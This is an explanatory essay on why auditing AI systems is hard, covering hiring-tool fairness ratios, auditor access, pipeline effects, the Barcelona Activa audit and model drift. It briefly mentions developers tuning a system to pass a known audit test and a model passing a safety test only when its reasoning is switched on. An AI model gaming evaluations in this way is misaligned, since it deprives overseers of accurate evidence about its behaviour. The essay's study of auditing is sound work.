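# Why auditing AI systems is hard when they are embedded in continually changing socio-technical systems

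## What is an AI audit, and what exactly is being audited?

In an AI audit, an auditor compares evidence about an AI system with a stated standard and reports a conclusion. Where possible, the auditor is independent of the people who built the system. Companies audit their own products before release, and some laws now require them to do so or to hire someone who will. Journalists and academics also audit systems, without asking permission. The practice is young, and auditors still disagree about what counts as an audit.

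*Auditing AI*, a 2026 book by the Marquand House Collective, defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system, as quoted by Diakopoulos in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026). Other definitions are stricter. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) want the auditor to set the criteria beforehand. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) want a concrete, named object of study, which rules out experiments on a model that the researchers trained themselves for the purpose. They also want the audit to serve accountability, so that somebody can act on the result.

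Different kinds of audit share four parts: a *target*, a *criterion*, *evidence* and a *conclusion*. The target is what the conclusion is about, and the criterion is the standard against which the auditor judges it. The step from evidence to conclusion separates an audit from a test. A test might show that an image classifier kept a certain accuracy on blurred pictures. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), an auditor has to judge whether such observations are enough to support the claim at issue, and state the limits of that judgement.

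### A small hiring audit

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 1,000 applications for shop jobs between January and March. A software company, the *provider*, supplies a tool that reads each application and scores it from 0 to 100. The chain is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the tool, and it invites everyone who scores above 70 to an interview. The chain hires an audit firm to find out whether the tool treats women and men fairly.

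The target is the tool's scores at a cutoff of 70, and the evidence is the log of the 1,000 applications. The firm still needs a criterion, and a common one is based on the *selection rate*, the share of a group's applicants who get through. The tool scored 180 of the 600 men above the cutoff, a selection rate of 30%, and 100 of the 400 women, a rate of 25%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the reference group's. With men as the reference group, the impact ratio for women is 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.83.

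Under the four-fifths rule for US employment in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure screens out one group disproportionately. At 0.83, the tool narrowly met this benchmark, so the firm reports that it did. If five of the 100 successful women had scored slightly lower, the ratio would have been 0.79.

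The benchmark may lose part of its official backing. The National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines that contain the rule, with final action projected for November 2026. Other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. Auditors can adopt 0.8 as a criterion even without a legal duty to do so.

Selection rates don't measure whether the tool picked suitable people. To find out, the firm could ask experienced recruiters to read all 1,000 applications without seeing the scores and mark each applicant as qualified or not. The firm could then calculate two more measures. The *true-positive rate* is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool let through, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of unqualified applicants whom it let through.

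| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 240 | 160 |
| Invited to interview | 180 | 100 |
| Invited and qualified | 144 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 25% |
| True-positive rate | 60% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 8.3% |
| Share of those invited who are qualified | 80% | 80% |

The tool passes the impact-ratio test. It also looks even-handed to a recruiter, because four in five of the men invited are qualified, and so are four in five of the women. But a qualified man has a 60% chance of an interview, while a qualified woman has a 50% chance. An auditor who required equal true-positive rates would therefore fail the tool on the same log.

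Something similar happened with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts the dispute. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false-positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning roughly that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Analysis with fairness-auditing software later validated both claims. The two sides disagreed about which criterion of fairness to apply, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

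Fairness is only one kind of criterion. *Robustness* is the degree to which a system keeps working acceptably when its inputs or conditions change. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to others, so a tool that copes with spelling mistakes may still fail on a new CV format. *Transparency* is the degree to which the people who need to know can find out how a system works, how its makers built it and how its users apply it. Auditors can assess a system's transparency, and they also depend on that transparency for evidence.

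### Who audits, and what they can see

Auditors may be in-house teams, contracted firms, regulators, or outsiders such as universities, newsrooms, campaign groups and sometimes ordinary users. Researchers define "internal" and "external" auditors differently, so a reader who sees "external audit" has to check whether the audited organisation hired the auditor. Cen and Alur call a firm that the company hires "external", while Birhane and colleagues call the same firm "internal" because it has a contract with the organisation, and keep "external" for people with no such contract.

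Researchers also disagree about how independent an audit must be. Birhane and colleagues accept a team inside the company if it works separately from the engineers who built the system. Diakopoulos calls a product team's check of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, observe that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies seldom publish the results. Practice falls well short of the stricter definitions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at how AI components fit into larger systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor, and that over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was supposed to be. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) points out that, without a settled standard, a claim that a system has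 been audited is hard to check.

What an auditor can conclude also depends on what the auditor can see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- With *black-box* access the auditor can only put in inputs and observe outputs. In the hiring case, that could mean submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the first name.
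- *Grey-box* access adds some limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words.
- *White-box* access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor retrain it to see what changes.
- *Outside-the-box* access covers the records around the model: training data, source code, documentation, internal test results, details of how the deployer uses it.

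According to Vadlamani and colleagues, in-house teams usually have white-box access, outside researchers usually have black-box access, and hired auditors and regulators fall in between, but this is only a tendency. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by the material an investigator can obtain, and its standard black-box case is a regulator who arrives after an incident. Its standard grey-box case, which uses a somewhat different definition from Casper's, is a company that deploys another firm's model. The supermarket chain is in this position. It has the logs and settings but not the weights or training data, and the audit firm it hires will not get those either unless the provider agrees.

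Auditors can learn a lot from a system's outputs alone. Danaé Metaxa describes an early case in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from search results in SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines had developed, and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias". More recently, Metaxa's group asked chatbots thousands of questions about abortion law and compared the answers with each state's law. Average accuracy was about 78%, ranging from 99% in Vermont to 44% in North Dakota. It was lower in states with more restrictive laws.

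Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access should be the minimum. It definitely shows the behaviour of the system itself, it protects trade secrets, and an auditor can repeat the same test after the provider changes how it trains the model. They concede that it cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues worry more about what black-box testing misses. No auditor can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs, the choice of queries biases the findings, and a developer who knows the test can tune the system to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. Both sides have a point when systems keep changing. A black-box test is the easiest kind to repeat, but an auditor who sees only outputs may have no way of knowing when a change has made a new test necessary. That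 information is usually in the provider's and the deployer's records.

### The system around the model

So far the audit's target has been the tool's scores. But the supermarket's applicants care about getting a job, and the scores are one step towards that. Researchers call the larger arrangement a *socio-technical system*, which consists of the technology, people, organisations, rules and affected population that interact to produce the outcomes.

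The idea of a socio-technical system comes from post-war studies of work, particularly in British coal mines. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute in London, published a study of what happened when mines introduced the mechanised "longwall" method. Previously, small groups of miners had each worked a stretch of coal from cutting to loading. The new method split those tasks between three shifts. Each shift depended on the work of a previous shift it never met, and no group was responsible for the whole cycle. Output was disappointing and absenteeism rose, although the equipment was better. Trist and Bamforth concluded that one could not understand how the machinery performed without considering how the people around it were organised, and their Tavistock colleagues later argued that the two should be designed together.

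In the hiring example, the technical parts are the provider's model, the data it learned from, the software that turns a CV into text the model can read, and the website that collects the applications. The chain's managers chose the cutoff of 70. Recruiters look at the shortlist and may overrule it, store managers hold the interviews, and a personnel policy and employment law constrain them all. Applicants decide whether to apply, and they write their applications with some idea, right or wrong, of what the software rewards.

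An auditor could examine this hiring system at several levels. The narrowest is the model, tested on a file of old applications. A wider one is the product as the chain uses it, with the chain's own cutoff and applicants. The widest is the whole hiring process, including who gets a job. Birhane and colleagues found all of these levels in the 341 academic audit studies they collected. Some studies examined products, models or algorithms, and others examined training data. Still others, which they call ecosystem audits, examined the communities and surroundings in which a system operates. One ecosystem audit included workshops with front-line child-welfare workers and with families affected by the algorithms. *AI Auditing* (2024), a checklist published by the European Data Protection Board, defines auditing broadly, as a way to inspect AI systems "in their specific contexts".

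The choice of target matters because a finding about one target may not hold for another. Suppose recruiters skip shortlisted applicants with gaps in their work history, and more of those applicants are women. The tool's impact ratio would stay at 0.83, so the audit firm's report would still be correct about the scores, but the ratio for actual interviews would drop below 0.8.

### A conclusion with a date on it

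An AI audit differs from a financial audit in both access and method. Metaxa points out that a company under financial audit has to hand over its records, whereas most AI auditors work from the outside without the company's cooperation. The method has at least as much in common with the audit studies that social scientists began in the 1960s, to check whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws, as with accountancy.

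The second difference is about time. A financial auditor examines accounts that the company has closed on a date such as 31 December. Nothing the company does in February changes what it spent in October, and readers know the accounts cover a finished year. Financial auditors make one forward-looking judgement, about whether the company can stay in business for roughly the next twelve months, but they identify it as separate.

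The supermarket's audit also used a closed set of records, the applications from January to March. In Cen and Alur's terms, it was a retrospective audit, which evaluates past behaviour. But the chain paid for it to find out whether it could keep using the tool. Prospective audits, which auditors run before release or on hypothetical cases, are designed to anticipate future behaviour, but they too can only examine the version that exists on the day of the test.

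The firm concluded only that this version of the tool, at a cutoff of 70, gave the women who applied between January and March a selection rate 0.83 times that of the men. By November, the chain has shortened this to "independently audited for fairness" on its careers page. By then the provider may have updated the model, the chain may have lowered the cutoff to fill Christmas vacancies, and different people may be applying. Rules can also encourage people to treat an old audit as current. New York City, for instance, requires a bias audit of hiring tools only once a year after the first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the most capable general-purpose systems, warns that a conclusion that was accurate at the time may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". This can happen even if the auditors made no mistakes, because their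 evidence describes the system and its setting in the spring, and people rely on it to judge a later system in a setting that nobody has examined.

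## Why is testing the model not enough?

Hiring someone usually takes several decisions. Suppose another employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and hires in three stages. Software screens the applications, a recruiter phones the candidates who pass, and a store manager interviews those the recruiter recommends. An auditor examines each stage separately and finds an impact ratio of 0.9 at each one.

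| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software screen | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Phone call | 200 of 500 (40%) | 162 of 450 (36%) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Interview | 100 of 200 (50%) | 73 of 162 (45%) | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Each stage clears the 0.8 benchmark, but the whole process does not, because 10% of the men get a job and only 7.3% of the women do. An applicant's chance of getting a job is the product of the chances at each stage, so the ratios also multiply, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73. An auditor who tested only the software would correctly report a ratio of 0.9.

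Biases at different stages can also offset each other. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical company with 90 majority applicants and 10 minority applicants. It interviews 15 of the 90 and 5 of the 10, so minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview. If interviewers then hire minority candidates at a third of the majority's rate, both groups have the same overall chance of a job. An auditor who checked only the interview list would report a strong preference for minority applicants, while one who checked only the hiring decisions among interviewees would report a severe penalty against them.

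The multiplication is exact for selection rates. For true-positive rates, it holds only if every stage uses the same definition of "qualified", which Bower and colleagues point out is often unrealistic. Someone may be well suited to a job but have a poor CV because nobody advised them on writing one. The people who screen CVs would count that person as unqualified. Even if they treated everyone with a good CV equally, and the interviewers treated everyone they met equally, the process could still turn away a larger share of one group's suitable applicants.

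Even test results for every stage of a process sometimes don't show how fair the whole process is. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) use a standard called individual fairness, under which similar people should have similar chances. In one of their scenarios, a company hires people into teams and later promotes the best performer on each team. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally able and equally likely to be hired. The company puts Ana on a team with a more experienced colleague, perhaps so that she has a mentor, and puts Ben with weaker colleagues. The hiring is fair, and each promotion is fair within its team, but Ben gets promoted and Ana doesn't. The paper proves that such unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages.

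Conversely, *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that a designer can combine seemingly unfair components into a fair system. An audit of one component can therefore make the whole system seem more or less fair than it is.

### Properties of the whole

Ana's disadvantage is an *emergent property*, which means it arises from how the parts of a system interact and can't be found by examining any one part. The Journal of Petroleum Technology gives the example of ants, which wander aimlessly and die when alone but build nests and divide the work when a few thousand are together.

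Safety engineers have used this idea for decades. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". In the most likely explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999, the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. The software took the signal for touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. The legs and the software each behaved as designed, so more thorough testing of either one alone would probably not have revealed the problem. Leveson concludes that safety is "a system property, not a component property" in her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014).

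Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, make a similar claim about fairness. They argue that fairness belongs to social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that it is a mistake to apply the word to a tool in isolation. Computer scientists learn to describe a component by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else, a habit called abstraction. The paper describes five traps that follow from it:

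- The *framing trap* is leaving out part of the system that determines whether outcomes are fair. A company might guarantee that its risk scores keep racial disparities below a certain level. If judges follow the scores only some of the time, the guarantee may not hold for the people they actually detain.
- People fall into the *portability trap* when they reuse a tool in a setting it wasn't designed for. French engineers once sent generators and light bulbs to West Africa, where they failed because the designers hadn't considered how villages would share a generator or pay for electricity.
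- The *formalism trap* is mistaking a formula for the whole concept. In US law the 0.8 threshold is only a first step. The employer can reply that the test is job-related, and the applicant can then try to show that an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative existed.
- The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how people and organisations respond to a new technology. When two hospitals introduced CT scanners, the machines became part of an existing power struggle between radiologists and technicians.
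- Designers who never ask whether technology is the right answer fall into the *solutionism trap*. If defendants miss court hearings because they are poor, paying their bus fares might work better than predicting who will be absent.

The paper is written for designers, but auditors can also choose too narrow a target, apply an old result to a new setting or judge a system by one ratio. The argument is conceptual, though, and includes no measurement of how much a narrow audit misses. Selbst and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can include all of society in a test. They recommend drawing the test's boundary around at least one technical and one social element, and telling readers where it is.

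### The Barcelona audit

Few auditors get the records of a whole hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) uses such records from Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, which matches job seekers with employers' vacancies. The records run from September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords and uses them to search a commercial recruitment platform called TalentClue. The platform returns a list of matching profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews and hires. The agency kept no record of the keywords, the candidates the search excluded, or the analysts' reasons for their choices.

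The overall figures for men and women looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. It corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlisting rates for different kinds of job were less even:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
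| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid jobs, and worse for the rest. In real estate and architecture, they were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of the shortlist. The vacancies matched to women also paid an average of €1,147 less a year, and they paid less within 15 of 20 sectors. For women aged 46 to 55, the impact ratio in shortlisting was 0.77. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, but this is based on 285 entries, about ten of which led to a shortlist, and Galdón-Clavell treats it as indicative only.

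The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. Older people may not have registered, or employers and analysts may have screened them out. Someone may also have removed older candidates from the data while preparing it, in which case the finding is about the agency's records, not its treatment of older people. Selection rates could not have revealed the absence, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell noticed it by comparing the candidates with the city's labour force.

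The results also changed over time. The shortlisting rate for men was about 6.5 percentage points higher than for women in 2017, but less than 1.3 points higher in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, from about 18% to about 9%. That can account for only part of the change, because halving both rates would still have left a gap of more than 3 points. Assuming roughly equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio rose from about 0.7 to almost 0.9. An auditor applying the 0.8 benchmark would have failed the agency in 2017 and passed it in 2022, although the audit found no record of anyone retraining the model or deliberately intervening. The data are not enough to determine whether the agency began to treat women more fairly or whether the mix of candidates and vacancies changed.

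There are several reasons to be careful with these results. The records contain no qualifications, skills or work experience, so nobody can check whether the men on the shortlists were better suited to the jobs. Gender is missing from 24% of the entries. A candidate whom the analysts considered for 20 vacancies counts 20 times, which probably makes the results of the statistical tests look more certain than they are. Because the study is observational, it cannot show how much the pool of candidates, the platform and the analysts each contributed to the disparities, and Galdón-Clavell doesn't claim that any one of them was the cause. A European Union research project supported the work, but the author's firm, Eticas, sells audits, and the paper recommends continuous evaluation with help from independent providers.

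The paper also overstates one contrast by presenting the overall parity between men and women as what a model-only audit would have found. The figures run from registration to hiring, so they already include the choices of analysts and employers, and the agency doesn't systematically collect outcomes after shortlisting. This comparison between a total and its parts is good evidence that overall parity can hide disparities, but weaker evidence about what a test of TalentClue alone would have shown.

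A model's predictions can hide disparities in how it treats different groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the predictions. Ferrara proposes testing whether the explanations for the model's decisions differ between groups, even when the outcomes do not.

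### What the provider and the deployer can't see

In Barcelona, nobody outside TalentClue could test the model properly because the company did not give the agency or the audit team its matching rules, its signal weights or the results of any fairness tests. When few women appeared in a search, the agency couldn't tell whether the platform had ranked them low or the analyst's keywords had excluded them. Analysts could also filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency didn't record whether they did.

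Providers know how their model works, but they may not know whom a customer shortlisted or hired. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data once the systems are in use, but Galdón-Clavell notes that in hiring, deployers hold much of that data. Vadlamani and colleagues note more generally that no single actor can see everything a complex AI system does.

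Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies demand access to documentation, test results and operational data before they deploy a system. This is sensible, since a customer has more leverage before signing a contract than after. In Barcelona, however, such access would not have supplied all the missing evidence, because much of it concerned the agency's own staff.

### Is safety a property of the model?

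AI safety researchers have a similar dispute about misuse. Companies usually *red-team* a model before releasing it, meaning that testers try to make it do something harmful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024 that such tests can't establish that a model is safe. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, appeared in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology.

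Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The text is an ordinary work email, and only the attachment, which the model has no access to, is malicious. A model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails to avoid writing phishing emails. The essay makes the same argument about biological weapons, where most of a terrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, and about disinformation, where a model can supply accurate summaries that someone else puts into a misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences should mostly be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its outputs. For phishing, these defences include email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

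Their position is less absolute than the title suggests. They accept that some outputs are harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce them. They think their argument applies to bias and accidents too, but less strongly. They also want red-teaming to continue, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

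Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. A law teacher who commented on the essay at AI as Normal Technology thought the title overstated the case. People can misuse planes and medicines, but regulators still check that both are safe in ordinary use.

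The case for testing the model itself is strongest for dangerous knowledge. Testers can question a model before anyone builds a product with it to find out whether it can guide a novice through the difficult steps of growing a pathogen. The answer will be relevant to every product that uses the model. A fairness result doesn't carry over from one product to another, because it depends on the applicants and the cutoff. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. They were judging the models of early 2024, and testers need to test newer models to find out whether that judgement still holds. Their proposal to use red-teaming as an early warning also depends on tests of what a model can do.

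But a test of a model's knowledge doesn't measure harm. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog post, imagines a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Users couldn't get information about pathogens out of it, however much the model inside knew. Conversely, a model may gain abilities it lacked in the test if a developer connects it to a search engine or trains it further. Testing the model alone is still worthwhile for dangerous capabilities, and the results can justify safeguards, but somebody also has to test whether those safeguards work in the finished product.

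### How wide should an audit be?

Wide audits find more kinds of harm than narrow ones, but they are worse at finding the cause. An auditor who sends the hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the name can attribute any consistent difference in the scores to the name. But an auditor cannot rerun five years of recruitment in Barcelona with different analysts to see what effect the analysts had. Experiments on a system's human users can provide some of this evidence, but most wide audits rely on records of what happened.

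The theory of pipelines shows the same trade-off. Dwork and colleagues accept that testing a whole pipeline as a single unit would catch unfairness, though it might miss some subtler kinds. But such a test gives the designers of any one stage no explicit guidance about what to change. The result also applies only to the pipeline tested, so an employer that changed how it awards bonuses could no longer rely on it. They propose designing the early stage to stay fair in combination with any of a family of later stages, so that the teams only have to agree on what the family contains. This mathematical guarantee depends on later managers keeping within the agreed limits.

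Wide audits also tempt auditors to divide the data into ever smaller groups. According to Ferrara, comparing a single ratio with a fixed threshold produces false alarms in small groups, where the numbers are mostly noise, and misses real disparities in large ones. If an employer interviews 4 of 10 older women and 5 of 10 older men, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.8, and one more rejection among the women would lower it to 0.6.

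US employment practice has tried to combine the two levels. Under the "bottom line" rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, an employer first checks the total selection process for adverse impact. If there is any, the employer should examine each component. If there isn't, federal agencies will not usually expect the employer to look further. This saves effort, but it would have missed the disparities in Barcelona.

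The U.S. Supreme Court had already limited the rule's reach in 1982, in *Connecticut v. Teal*. Black employees challenged a written exam that they had to pass to be considered for promotion. Black candidates had passed at about 68% of the rate of white candidates, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Court held that this favourable overall result was no defence, because the law protects each individual's opportunities and promoting other Black candidates did not help those the exam had excluded. The planned rescission of the guidelines is now under White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding them would not undo the ruling, which interprets the statute itself.

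An auditor can reasonably start with the widest process that has records, compare the people in it with the people who could have been in it, and then test individual stages where the numbers look wrong. This requires records from each handover. If Barcelona Activa had logged its analysts' keywords and the profiles each search excluded, an auditor could have compared the candidates before and after the search and begun to separate the platform's effect from the analysts'.

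Wide audits are also harder to keep current. A finding about who gets hired can go out of date for the same reasons as a finding about a tool's scores, but also when a recruiter leaves, a manager rewrites the interview questions, or the employer starts advertising jobs elsewhere.

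## Why does an audit result go out of date?

An audit result can go out of date even if nobody changes the system. Suppose a model selects 50% of applicants with shop experience and 10% of those without it, regardless of group. In group A, 60% of applicants are experienced, so the selection rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. In group B, 50% are experienced, so the rate is 30%. The impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.34, or 0.88, so the model meets the 0.8 benchmark.

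Over the next year the employer advertises in new places and attracts many school-leavers from group B. Only 30% of group B's applicants are now experienced, so the group's selection rate falls to 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. The impact ratio is now 0.65, although the model would treat any given applicant exactly as before. The ratio drops below 0.8 once fewer than 43% of group B's applicants are experienced. An auditor who knew the two selection probabilities could have put that 43% warning level in the original report.

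### Changes in the cases and changes in their meaning

Statisticians write X for what a system knows about a case and Y for the outcome it predicts. P(X) describes how common each kind of case is. P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X, describes how likely an outcome is for a case of that kind. Together they make up everything the system meets, because P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X). Either factor can change between the audit, at time 0, and some later time t:

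- *Distribution shift* is a change in the cases: Pₜ(X) ≠ P₀(X).
- *Concept drift* is a change in how the cases relate to the outcome: Pₜ(Y | X) ≠ P₀(Y | X).

Usage varies. Some researchers call any change in either factor a distribution shift, and use "covariate shift" for a change in P(X) alone.

The school-leavers are an example of distribution shift. For an example of concept drift, suppose the chain replaces its tills with self-checkouts, so experience matters less. The share of applicants who would do the job well falls from 80% to 60% among those with experience and rises from 30% to 50% among those without. If the applicants are the same as at the time of the audit, the selections are also the same, and the impact ratio stays at 0.88. But among the people selected from group A, the share who would do the job well falls from 74% to 59%, assuming they are typical of applicants with the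 same experience.

An employer can spot distribution shift in its application log if the log records the relevant characteristics. Concept drift is harder to spot because the employer has to know how well people did in the job, which it learns months later and only about the people it hired.

### What happened at Instacart

*AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that Instacart, a US grocery delivery service, used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. The paper reports that the algorithm's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when Covid-19 changed people's shopping habits.

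Their source is a Fortune article, Vanian's *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), which differs from their account in some respects. The model predicted whether a product would be in a particular shop, and Instacart suggested choosing a replacement if the chance was low. The wording is ambiguous, but the 93% and 61% seem to measure how many items Instacart's shoppers found. VentureBeat likewise reported a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found. The fall therefore probably reflects empty shelves as well as bad predictions.

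Brecker and colleagues also suggest that Instacart noticed the problem too late, whereas Vanian reports that the falling metric alerted the engineers. Vanian's article doesn't mention an audit or certificate either, so Instacart is a good example of how quickly a model can become outdated, but it isn't evidence that an audit failed.

Instacart's engineers started training the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updating its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the metric was back to about 85%. Instacart later described adding adjustable thresholds that determine which products customers can buy. Staff can set these differently for each retailer, location or type of product without retraining the model. These changes were sensible, but each would have made an audit of the earlier system out of date.

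### The impermanence study

Brecker and colleagues spoke to 26 experts in 25 interviews between August and November 2022 to learn how such changes affect the people who assess AI systems. Four of the experts were assessors, eight were researchers, and fourteen were technical staff such as data scientists and machine-learning engineers.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of change. Change *by accident* happens when nobody meant to alter the system, for instance because the world moved on or a new camera produces different images. The property company Zillow lost $304 million after its algorithm failed to adjust to a changing market and overestimated the value of houses. Change *through updates* happens when developers retrain a system or add to it. Change *by design* happens when a system keeps learning while people use it. From the interviews, the researchers derived eight implications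 for assessment:

1. Assessors struggle to tell desired changes from undesired ones. Retraining may improve a system or introduce bias, and nobody can reliably foresee which new records will alter its decisions. Many organisations avoid retraining for this reason.
2. Assessors can test for outside changes only to a limited extent, because data about customers' future habits don't exist yet. A simulation depends on the assessor's guesses about what will change.
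3. Opaque models are hard to reassess. If different lighting alters an image system's decisions, an assessor may not realise that the system was relying on the light.
4. Rare cases may turn up only after the assessment. One healthcare system used people's steps to detect illnesses, and it did well in tests. It later failed on someone whose rare illness affected their movement differently, and the developers at first blamed the sensor.
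5. Human bias can return. Developers may delete a characteristic such as sex, but other variables can carry the same information, and a system that keeps learning can pick up bias from new data. Human reviewers may not notice, because the biased decisions resemble the organisation's past ones.
6. A result may not hold when an organisation extends the system to another region or another company. Interviewees described extensions that failed, so that developers had to go back to the earlier model.
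7. The life of a result depends on users and surroundings as well as on the system. A model that predicted a bakery's sales of bread rolls perfectly three years ago is probably wrong today, even if nobody has altered it. Brecker and colleagues therefore reject fixed validity periods, such as the three years for data protection certificates under EU law.
8. Some systems are supposed to change. Traditional schemes require a new assessment after any substantial change, but a self-learning system may change faster than anyone can assess it. Assessors often have to retest the whole system after each round of learning, and the cost is one of the main reasons why organisations avoid such systems.

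Not all of these examples show a result going out of date. The healthcare system hadn't changed when it encountered the rare illness. The original test was incomplete, and repeating it every month would not have helped. Extending a system to another region changes where it is used, which an auditor can deal with by stating where the result applies.

The seventh implication matters most for audit rules, because many rules require a new audit only when the system changes. Brecker and colleagues point out that static systems often reach the market while self-learning ones do not, although a static system can also stop meeting the standard.

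The study shows what experts worry about, but it doesn't measure how often results go out of date or how fast. Most of the interviewees worked in Europe, and few were assessors. The interviews ended in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can't learn much from them about the hosted language models that many companies now build on.

### When the provider changes the model

A *hosted* language model runs on its provider's computers. Customers send it text and receive text back through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Suppose the company that sells the supermarket its screening tool built the tool on such a model. The provider can then change how the tool behaves by changing the model, even if the company and the supermarket do nothing.

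The provider may retrain the model, which alters its weights, or store the weights less precisely to save money. It may also edit the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives before the user's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

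Some changes are mistakes that the provider doesn't notice. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its model Claude give worse answers. The faults went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one version of Claude, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

*Agents*, which use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, have more parts that can change. For example, an agent that shortlists job applicants for a supermarket chain might look up past employers with a search tool, read the chain's hiring guidelines and keep notes on recruiters' decisions. A change to any of these could affect its results even if the model stays the same. If a manager rewrites the guidelines to favour people who can work weekends, the agent reads the new version and may rank applicants differently. If its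 notes record that recruiters rejected people with career gaps, it may mark down the next such applicant. A change to the search tool could also alter what it finds about past employers.

A deployer can change a system just by adjusting a setting. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may pass a safety test when it reasons before answering and fail the same test with its reasoning switched off. Users often shorten or switch off the reasoning to save time and money.

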